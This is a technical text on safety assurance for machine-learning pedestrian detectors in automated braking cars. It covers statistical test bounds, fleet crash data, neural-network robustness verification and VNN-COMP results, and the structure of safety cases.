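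## Estimating rare failure rates from test data

If test encounters occur in the same proportions as on the road, a team can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate even when no failures occur in the tests. This limit is in the same units as a safety requirement. Testing is a practical way to establish moderate limits, but the strictest ones would require hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

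### The 3/n bound

Suppose the braking car's detector misses the pedestrian with probability $p$ in each encounter. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The team looks for the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

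$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about $3/n$. If the true probability were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The probability that the detector is good enough also depends on what the team knew before testing, so it need not be 95%.

For a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act), the exact formula $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ gives 29,956 tests without a failure. To allow one failure and still pass, the team has to plan about 47,400 tests. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the same formula gives about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years of continuous testing on one system.

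The braking car's detector was allowed to miss one pedestrian in 2,000 encounters. Showing that it meets this limit takes 5,990 encounters without a miss. In ordinary driving, the car has to brake on its own only once in 1,000 hours, so collecting that many encounters would take about 6 million hours. On a test track, where each encounter takes five minutes, it would take about 500 hours.

This shortcut does not work for needless braking, which can happen at any moment on a clear road. If the car is allowed to do this once in a million hours, the team needs 3 million hours of ordinary driving, which would take 1,000 cars about four months of driving day and night.

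### What the tests must be like

The calculation is valid only if the team samples test cases as they would occur in real use, keeps the tests independent of one another, judges every result correctly and leaves the system unchanged.

**Curated data sets violate the first premise.** Pai's formula weights errors by the operational profile, which is the frequency with which each input occurs in use. Bensalem and colleagues note that this weighted error rate equals the probability of failure on demand as IEC 61508 defines it. Developers usually assemble data sets for variety or convenience. If 1% of real encounters involve someone pushing a pram or a bicycle, and the data set contains none, the detector could miss all of these people and still pass 29,956 tests, although its true miss rate would be a hundred times the limit.

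Ordinary software has the same problem. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that an operating system's reliability varies greatly between sites, and that nobody could convert a result from one environment into a result for another.

**Video frames are not independent tests.** Fifty minutes of video at ten images a second contain 30,000 frames but might show only 40 pedestrians. If the detector either finds or misses a person throughout an encounter, the team has 40 tests and can claim a limit of about 7%, rather than the one in 10,000 that 30,000 independent tests would support. Even separate encounters may not be fully independent if the team recorded them on one street on one rainy evening.

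The third premise depends on accurate labels. If one recorded pass is really a miss that the annotator also overlooked, the correct bound is $4.7/n$ instead of $3/n$. Checking an answer also often takes longer than producing it, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

**Retraining violates the last premise.** When developers retrain the network on a person it missed, they create a new, untested system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can increase unreliability without limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. The count of failure-free tests therefore restarts at zero. The team also needs fresh test data, because the network will probably pass on the images used to retrain it.

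The National Academies note that the mix of inputs inevitably changes in real applications, so a test result gradually goes out of date even if the team doesn't change the network.

### The limit for ultra-high reliability

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system whose allowed probability of failure in a ten-hour mission is $10^{-9}$, which requires a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing until a single failure occurred would take, on average, 1,141,550 years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

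Speeding up the tests helps only if the system rarely has to handle an input. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that handles one input a month would need 16 days of testing. A flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, so it would need more than a million years of testing at the same speed.

Developers can also estimate a program's future failure rate by extrapolating from how quickly it improves as they fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely do. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about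 a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Developers might also build two versions separately, test each to a moderate level and multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both would fail at once. This estimate is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

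Showing that joint failures are rare is as hard as the original problem. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. A team could test them for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. If it then assumed that the versions fail independently, it would underestimate their joint failure rate by a factor of about 1,000. Independence is even harder to justify for two networks trained on the same images.

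Littlewood and Strigini express the limit as a forecast. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can give only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be failure-free. To give a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need a billion hours of testing without a failure.

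They claim that nobody can demonstrate a rate as low as $10^{-9}$ failures per hour before the software enters service. They don't consider the requirement excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of a single such failure. They also don't deny that very reliable software exists, since years of use on many copies can reveal it afterwards.

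According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### What driverless mileage shows

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because it requires observing about 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to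 show that the injury rate is no higher than the reported human rate.

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has since covered almost 275 million miles. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five US cities and their surroundings by the end of June 2026, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo (2026) compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period, regardless of who was at fault.

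The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, separately compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over about 50 million miles in four cities. Driverless car companies must report minor contacts that ordinary drivers would not report, so a direct comparison would be unfair. The IIHS therefore read the federal crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

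The crash counts behind the percentages can be calculated from the published figures. Waymo reports 47 fewer serious crashes, a 94% reduction, which implies 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes. The intervals in the table assume that crashes are independent and that the human rates are exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

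| Type of crash | Miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo, to March 2026) | 221 million | 3 | 50 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Any injury (Waymo, to June 2026) | 271 million | About 185 | About 1,026 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Reportable to the police (IIHS) | About 50 million | About 64 | About 203 | 68% | 60% to 76% |

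This is strong evidence that the fleet has crashed less often than the average human driver on the same roads. The IIHS result matters most because Waymo did not choose which crashes to count, although IIHS relied on the company for mileage data. IIHS found that the crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

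It is less clear how much of the difference is due to the driving software. Infobae reports the objection that many human-driven cars are old, so modern automatic emergency braking may explain part of the difference. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's headline figures also combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not answer Kalra and Paddock's question about fatalities.

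Fleet data satisfy the first three premises better than most tests do. The encounters come from real traffic, most crashes are separate events, and people generally notice a serious one. But the data describe the whole system, and the detector may miss many pedestrians who aren't hit because another sensor finds them or they step out of the way. The fleet record gives the product in the crash formula by Salay and colleagues, but not the separate factors. A manufacturer that put the same detector in a car with a single camera could not rely on Waymo's record.

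The record is also weak evidence about a new software version, because mileage collected over several years almost certainly mixes many versions. The fleet drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. If every car switched to a new version, it would take less than a month to show that the version was no worse than human drivers, which requires about 13 million miles without a serious crash. Showing that it was as good as the previous versions would require about 220 million such miles, or more than a year of driving, and many passengers would have relied on it by then.

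### Prior knowledge

Bayesian methods start from a probability that expresses what the engineers believe before testing, and update it with the results. Suppose they are confident, with probability $\theta$, that the system practically never fails, and have no idea about the remaining cases. In the worst case, the failure probability is then just above the limit $p$, where failures are hardest to find. To be 95% sure that the system meets the limit, they need about

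$$n = \frac{1}{p}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

tests without a failure. For a limit of one in 10,000, even odds at the start lead to 29,444 tests, almost the same as without a prior. Starting from 90% confidence, the engineers need only about 7,500. That saves a lot of work, but for one failure in a billion hours it still leaves 85,000 years.

If $\theta$ is 95%, a team needs no tests, because it already believes the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar result with a different kind of prior. If a team tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without a failure, it essentially has to believe in that level of reliability before testing starts.

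The method keeps all four premises about the tests but drops the assumption that the tests are the only evidence. It adds a prior, which someone has to justify. A good record with earlier products is a possible but weak source for the prior. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ earlier projects and nothing else is known, its chance of succeeding again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$ by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, or 11 in 12 after ten projects. This assumes that someone has verified the earlier successes and that the new project resembles the old ones.

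Engineers can sometimes argue that a small conventional program may contain no faults, but Bensalem and colleagues consider that claim implausible for a neural network because its failures are too easy to find.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what an assessor can safely conclude from an expert's uncertain claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a detector fails at most once in 100,000 demands. If the expert is wrong, the detector might fail every time, so the chance of a failure on the next demand could be as high as about 1%. The expert's doubt contributes far more to that figure than the claimed failure rate does. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a doctoral thesis on related methods, suggests that very conservative results can at least warn regulators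 about claims that rest on less rigorous reasoning.

### Robustness weighted by use

Bensalem and colleagues, who include the reliability researcher Xingyu Zhao, describe a measure of reliability that combines generalisation with robustness. In models of this kind, engineers divide the possible inputs into small cells, each containing an image and slightly altered versions of it. They estimate the share $\lambda_c$ of inputs in cell $c$ that the network gets wrong, and weight it by the probability of meeting that cell in use:

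$$p = \sum_c \Pr(c)\,\lambda_c$$

As a simplified example with three very large cells, suppose 90% of encounters happen in daylight, where the detector misses one person in 100,000. Another 9% happen at dusk with people in light clothing, where it misses one in 5,000, and 1% happen at dusk with people in dark coats, where it misses one in 200. The overall miss rate is then 0.0077%, which is within a limit of 0.01%. If dark coats at dusk instead make up 3% of encounters and daylight 88%, the rate more than doubles to 0.018%, which is over the limit.

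The tests don't need to contain the same mix of cases as real use, because the weights correct for the difference. A computer can also generate thousands of altered images from one labelled image, so the team needs fewer labels.

However, the team must know how often each cell occurs, and must assume that every image in a cell has the same correct answer and that the generated alterations resemble the differences between real images. Both assumptions are more plausible if the cells are small, but then there are far more cells. If engineers describe an image by only 20 features with ten levels each, they get $10^{20}$ cells. Nearly all of these contain no test images, so the engineers have to guess their failure rates from neighbouring cells.

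### Sampling the rare scenarios more often

In importance sampling, engineers deliberately run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then give each failure less weight. If scenario $x$ has probability $p(x)$ on the road and $q(x)$ in the test programme, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}_f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_f(x_i)$, as in Pai's formula, is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

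Suppose a child runs out from behind a van in one encounter in 10,000, and the car fails to stop in 2% of those cases. On the road, that is one failure in 500,000 encounters. In a simulator, the team can run 1,000 encounters, have a child run out in half of them, and expect ten failures. Each failure has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimate is $10 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000$, or two in a million, which is the correct contribution of these failures to the overall rate.

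The method doesn't require tests to be drawn as in real use, but it does require engineers to know how much rarer each scenario is on the road than in the tests. If children run into the road ten times as often as the team believes, the estimate is ten times too low. When the tests are run in a simulator, the estimate also depends on how realistic the simulator is.

When frequencies are uncertain, engineers can calculate the risk for a range of them and use the highest result. The National Academies recommend something similar for benchmark data sets, which would include how severe the harm in each scenario could be. Developers would then have to keep the risk tolerable for every mix of scenarios in a given range.

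None of these mixes includes scenarios the team never thought of, so importance sampling can give a precise estimate that leaves out failures in those scenarios. Ordinary road testing would eventually include them, but it might take millions of miles to encounter them often enough.

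## Robustness and its relation to safety

Testing can cover only a tiny share of the images a detector will process. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values from 0 to 255. If each value can change by at most 1, there are about $10^{1465}$ versions of that image. Nobody could test them all, but a program can sometimes prove in under two minutes that a network gives the same answer for every one. Engineers then call the network robust around that image. They also use "robust" for two other properties, which require different evidence.

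### Three properties with one name

A network $f$ is locally robust at an input $x$ if small changes never alter its output:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change to any one input number. For images, researchers usually give it as a fraction of the brightness range, so $\varepsilon = 2/255$ allows a change of up to two steps on the 0–255 scale. This definition does not require the model's answer to be correct.

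The second property is accuracy under natural corruption, such as rain, blur or camera noise:

$$A_c = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)$$

$P$ is the mix of images $x$ and correct answers $y$ used in development, and $c$ adds the corruption at a chosen strength.

The third is accuracy when the images come from a different mix $Q$, for example because the car has moved to another country:

$$A_Q = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big(f(x) = y\big)$$

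| Property | What changes | Which cases count | Correct answers needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Each input number, by up to $\varepsilon$ | Every case, including the worst | No |
| Accuracy under corruption | How a known scene looks | The average over test images | Yes |
| Accuracy under distribution shift | The scenes themselves | The average over new images | Yes |

Tamponi and colleagues group robustness to corruption and shift as natural robustness, and contrast it with adversarial robustness, which concerns changes that someone deliberately chooses to cause errors. Distinguishing corruption from shift is still useful in practice, because a team can test for blur by blurring images it already has, but needs new images to test how the detector performs on another country's streets and clothing.

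### Proving that an output cannot change

A network with two inputs is enough to show how a robustness proof works:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad s=h_1+h_2-1$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network reports a pedestrian if the score $s$ is positive. For the input (1, 0.2), $h_1$ is 1.2, $h_2$ is 0.8 and the score is 1, so the network reports a pedestrian.

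Bound propagation replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network.

| Quantity | Range for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Range for $\varepsilon = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| $x_2$ | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| $h_1$ | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| $h_2$ | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0 to 1.6 |
| $s$ | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.6 to 2.6 |

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the score is always positive, which certifies that no permitted change can make the model miss the pedestrian. For $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the calculated range includes negative scores, so the calculation is inconclusive. The true minimum score is 0.2. The calculated range is too wide because $h_1$ is smallest when $x_2$ is −0.2 and $h_2$ is smallest when $x_2$ is 0.6, and $x_2$ cannot have both values at once.

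Branch-and-bound solves this by splitting the problem into pieces and bounding each one separately. If the program cuts the range of $x_2$ into pieces of width $w$, the score in each piece is at least $0.2 - w$. Two pieces give a bound of −0.2, four give 0, which is still not positive, and eight give 0.1, which completes the proof. Cutting the range of $x_1$ instead would not help, because the piece that starts at 0.6 would keep the bound of −0.6. Which range the program cuts can therefore determine whether it finishes in time.

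Modern programs also get tighter bounds by describing each neuron with linear expressions in the inputs instead of a plain range. In this example, neither ReLU receives a negative number when $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, so the score is $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)-1 = 2x_1-1$. Because the $x_2$ terms cancel, the program finds the minimum of 0.2 without any cutting.

At $\varepsilon = 0.45$, $x_1 - x_2$ can be slightly negative, so $h_2$ may be active or zero. The program can treat these as two cases. If $h_2$ is active, the score is $2x_1 - 1$, which is at least 0.1. If $h_2$ is zero, $x_2$ is at least as large as $x_1$, so the score, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, is also at least 0.1. Twenty such neurons can produce over a million cases. According to the National Academies, this exponential growth is why precise methods struggle even with medium-sized networks.

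Some properties are false. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, the permitted inputs include the counterexample (0.4, 0.2), for which the score is −0.2 and the network misses the pedestrian.

### Adversarial and corruption testing

Testers can also search for counterexamples directly. A common method, projected gradient descent, calculates how the score responds to each input and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the score. It then pulls any input that has left the permitted range back into it, and repeats. In the small network, only $x_1$ affects the score near the original input, so the search lowers $x_1$ and reaches (0.4, 0.2).

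This search is fast, but a failed search does not prove robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a set of 60 problems, some of which contain counterexamples designed to be hard for such searches to find (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). A simple program that relied on projected gradient descent found none of these counterexamples, while the competition's overall winner found 45.

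An adversarial change can also move a network's score much more than random noise of the same size. Suppose a score is the sum of 3,072 pixel values. An attacker who lowers each value by one step lowers the score by 3,072. If each value instead rises or falls by one step at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. A network can therefore be easy to attack and still perform well under ordinary camera noise. Robustness concerns whether a bad input exists, whereas a safety requirement usually limits how often one occurs. In the two-input network, uniform noise over the range at $\varepsilon = 0.6$ would cause a miss in about 7% of cases.

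In corruption testing, a team adds rain, blur or noise to labelled images at several strengths and measures the miss rate at each. Sahu and Carlan's stop-sign test with artificial snow is an example. Because the result is a rate, the team can weight it by how often the condition occurs in use.

The measured rate is reliable only to the extent that the artificial rain resembles real rain. EASA's MLEAP summary distinguishes changes to an image at the level of pixels, domains, objects, scenes and scenarios. A program that draws streaks over a photograph imitates the effect of rain on pixels. Real rain also changes the scene, because people put up umbrellas and hoods that hide their heads, and wet roads reflect headlights. The team therefore needs photographs taken in real rain as well.

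### What verification programs could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit, and the program must produce either a proof or a counterexample. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 programs, and the main track had 24 sets of problems. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

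The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. For each of six sets, the table gives the most problems that any one program solved.

| Task | Parameters per network | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
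| Classifying reworded sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 | 139 | 39 |
| Larger photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |

The 94% is the share of problems the winner solved, not the share of images on which a typical network is robust. Nearly a third of the problems concern the small sentence classifiers, and without those problems the winner's share falls to 91%. Several image sets also exclude problems that a simple method could already solve.

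The traffic sign results are the most worrying for road vehicles. The three networks use a simplified design meant for small computers, and the best one recognises 96% of German signs. No program proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and the winning program found counterexamples to 36. However, the problems use only nine images, and some allow fairly large changes of up to 15 brightness steps.

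In 2025 the National Academies judged verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind current perception models. The result for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, shows that a network's size alone no longer prevents verification. But some of those 18 problems change only a single pixel, and each VGG-16 image has about 150,000 input values, compared with 6.2 million for a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image from a car camera. The National Academies' judgement therefore still seems right for a detector that must cope with changes to the whole image.

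An engineer who uses a proof as safety evidence also has to trust the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition received penalties for wrong results or missing counterexamples. One unfinished program with a known bug received 955 of these penalties, and the winning program received one. The organisers generally do not know the right answers, so they can detect a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample.

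A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while no other program solved more than 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but the designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not reveal unsound programs. ACT received ten penalties on other sets. The organisers eventually want to require every program to supply a proof that others can check. Such proofs would also help with programs like Vibecheck, which came second and which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck received no penalties in the main track, but a proof that others can check would be stronger evidence that its results are correct.

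### When the original output is wrong

Suppose a team proves that the braking car's detector is robust at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ on thousands of test images. The team concludes that the detector meets its limit of one missed pedestrian in 2,000 encounters. This argument has four premises:

1. The detector's original output was right on each tested image.
2. The changes covered by the proof include those the car will meet in use.
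3. The tested images represent all the others.
4. The outputs covered by the proof are the ones that matter to the hazard.

Local robustness does not guarantee that the original output was right. A detector that never reports anyone is robust at every $\varepsilon$, but the car would never brake. A partly working detector can also be robust on an input it gets wrong. Suppose the two-input network receives (0.2, 0.1) for a person in a dark coat. The score is −0.6, so the network misses the person. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, bound propagation gives scores between −0.9 and −0.2. These are all negative, so the network is certified robust at this input even though its output is unsafe.

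Teams can avoid this problem by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the output is correct and provably stable. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255, classifies 83.5% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0%. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on a further 6.6%, so the true share of correct and stable outputs may be somewhat higher.

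Training for more robustness can also make a network less accurate on unaltered images. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 is right on only 57.2% of them. Bensalem and colleagues list robustness and accuracy among the properties that can conflict. A car maker that trained its detector this way might protect it from tiny changes to the image but cause more misses on ordinary images. The car maker would have to compare how the two effects change the hazard, because a robustness score would show only the improvement.

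### Changes the car will meet in use

A streak of rain might brighten a pixel by 100 steps, far more than the two steps in the team's proof. A much larger $\varepsilon$ would not solve this. Every brightness value is within 128 steps of middle grey, so at $\varepsilon = 128/255$ the permitted changes can turn any image into the same grey rectangle. No detector could then be robust on both a picture of a pedestrian and one of an empty road. Rain changes some pixels a lot in a particular pattern, but a single limit on every pixel allows all patterns of that size, including ones that erase the pedestrian.

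The National Academies similarly say that simple changes to an image often cannot describe the effects of weather. They suggest learning these effects with generative models, which are networks that produce images. A team trains a generator to alter an image realistically according to a few control numbers, and connects it to the network under test. The verifier then checks a range of control numbers instead of pixel values. A small change in a control number can alter thousands of pixels together, as real weather does.

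VNN-COMP 2026 included three problem sets that test realistic changes, although all three go back to 2023.

In one set of problems, a generator slants images of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks whether a classifier still classifies them correctly. Six programs solved all 72 problems, proving the classifier correct in 64 and finding counterexamples in eight. This work builds on research that the National Academies call promising. Digits are much simpler than street scenes, so the result mainly shows that the method works.

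**A car at a given distance.** A second set of 21 properties is more closely related to braking. One network generates the view from a car with another vehicle at a requested distance ahead, and four other inputs vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and a verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The two best verifiers proved 8 of the properties and found counterexamples to 12. A counterexample does not show which network is wrong, because the first may have generated an image with the vehicle at the wrong distance.

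The third set of problems tests camera movement, using a dense three-dimensional model of indoor scenes instead of a generator. The verifier receives each pixel's lowest and highest values as the camera moves, calculated from this model. The best programs solved 99 of 100 problems and proved 93. However, the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. A car at 60 km/h travels 1.67 metres between images taken 0.1 seconds apart, about 167,000 times the 0.01 mm movement. The pixel ranges probably contribute to this limit on movement size, because they also allow combinations of values that no camera movement would produce.

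With these methods, a team has to judge whether the generator or geometric model is realistic, rather than whether $\varepsilon$ is large enough. That is an improvement, since the team can compare generated rain with photographs of real rain. But a proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator never produces drops on the lens, the detector could pass verification and still fail whenever there are drops on the lens.

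### From the tested images to all the others

The MLEAP contractors found that robustness proofs are mostly local, except for some components with few inputs. A local proof for one photograph of a child on a crossing gives no guarantee for a photograph of another child.

The team has to go back to statistics to make a claim about images it has not tested. Suppose it takes one image from each of 6,000 separate encounters, drawn as they occur on the road, and the detector's output is right and provably stable for all of them. The team can then claim with 95% confidence, by the $3/n$ rule, that at most about one encounter in 2,000 would fail this check. At 100 seconds per image, the proofs would take one computer about a week.

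For small images, getting a network to pass every time would therefore be a bigger obstacle than computing time. A network trained specifically for robustness passes on 66% of small photographs. A detector can be safe without passing this check, because most of the changes it allows will never occur. But a team that relaxes the check for that reason has to show by other means how often harmful changes do occur.

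A further restriction, described by Bensalem and colleagues, is that methods for verifying local robustness can handle only a limited number of neurons or a limited number of altered inputs. A team might therefore prove robustness for a smaller version of its detector, or for changes to one corner of the image. It would still have to argue that the result holds for the full detector or the full image.

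### Which errors matter to the hazard

A robustness proof covers a particular output, and its guarantee may be stronger or weaker than the braking system needs. For example, if a small change to the input turns "pedestrian" into "cyclist", a proof that the label never changes will fail, even though the car should brake for either. A looser property that allows changes between labels requiring braking would suit the hazard better.

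Ladner and colleagues describe such a property for a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. It requires that after any permitted change, the detector still predicts at least one box for the original object with enough confidence. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 problems and found no counterexamples. This is encouraging if the concern is missed pedestrians, but the property does not limit extra boxes elsewhere in the image, which could make the car brake needlessly.

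The risk also depends on how long a disturbance lasts. The example car has five chances to detect each pedestrian, so a disturbance that affects one image does little harm, but a dirty lens can affect all five. In SMIRK, the safety cage never rechecks an object it has rejected, so a disturbance in a single image could stop the car from braking at all. The same detector with the same proof would therefore carry different risks in the two cars.

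Bensalem and colleagues warn that analysing the learned component alone may miss risks that arise from its interaction with the rest of the system. They propose analysing and testing the whole system first, then examining the component in detail. For robustness, a team could use the first step to find which disturbances, and of what duration, lead to a collision. It could then choose robustness properties that cover those disturbances instead of using the $\varepsilon$ customary in research.

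### Where robustness evidence supports a requirement

The four premises can all hold when a requirement specifies a disturbance and its range, and the component has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning.

Suppose a small network replaces the braking controller and receives only the distance to the pedestrian and the speed at which the car is approaching. It must command full braking whenever the true time to a collision is below 1.2 seconds. The distance reading may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres and the speed reading by up to 0.2 metres per second. At 15 metres per second, a collision is 1.2 seconds away at 18 metres. The worst readings in that situation are 18.5 metres and 14.8 metres per second, which give

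$$\frac{18.5}{14.8} = 1.25 \text{ seconds}$$

The network must therefore also brake for some readings that give more than 1.2 seconds. The team can require full braking for every reading within the error range of any state in which braking is necessary.

Each premise now has support. The braking rule specifies the correct output, so the proof cannot certify a wrong one. The error range comes from measurements of the sensors. Because there are only two inputs, distance and speed, the verifier can divide the whole operating range into small boxes and check every one. The output is the braking command, which directly affects the hazard.

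Some of the VNN-COMP problems resemble this case. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. One property to be checked limits how the estimate may respond when between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction, or to stay within an expected range for given readings. Seven programs solved all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. An engineer can compare a 5% change with a sensor's known accuracy, but can hardly do the same for a brightness change of 2/255 in a street scene. The robustness properties are still local, since each applies only around one recorded set of readings.

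Another set of problems covers every state within fixed limits. It contains 12 networks for control tasks with two to six state variables, and each network includes both the controller and a model of how the system moves. The verifier checks that the system respects its safety constraints and stays in states from which it can keep respecting them. Three programs solved all 12 problems, proving that the property holds in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

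Even these proofs depend on assumptions about the physical system. In a third set of problems, the verifier checks whether a controller keeps a drone stable. The two best programs solved all 80, 68 of them with proofs. But the problems model the drone with a small neural network trained to imitate a drone's motion in two dimensions. To apply the proofs to a real drone, engineers would have to measure how far its motion differs from the network's and include that difference in the property being proved. The braking controller needs a similar check, because its proof no longer applies if the distance sensor drifts by more than 0.5 metres.

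## Safety cases that connect evidence to requirements

A robustness proof or a run of failure-free tests supports a safety requirement only if someone can explain why. Engineers write this explanation and its assumptions in a safety case. After reviewing the literature, Wolny and colleagues had the impression that safety researchers agree on safety cases as the state of the art for AI systems. It is much less clear whether safety cases lead to better decisions.

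### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 2,000 encounters". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, usually through several smaller claims. The context specifies what a claim refers to, such as which version of the network and which roads. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not prove.

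Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the safety claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format for such trees that is common in industry. The notation has a symbol for claims that still lack support, so readers can see where the argument is unfinished.

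### An argument for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the braking car's detector has gone through 6,000 test encounters without a miss, where a miss means that it fails to find the person in any of the five images. The claims in the table apply to one fixed version of the network within the car's operational design domain. Each claim follows from the row below it if the assumption beside it is true.

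| Claim or evidence | Assumption needed to get here from the row below |
|---|---|
| 1. The detector misses pedestrians rarely enough for the risk to be tolerable | Valid threshold: one miss in 2,000 encounters keeps the risk tolerable |
| 2. In use, the detector will miss at most one pedestrian in 2,000 encounters | Unchanged environment: roads, people and lighting stay as they were during the tests |
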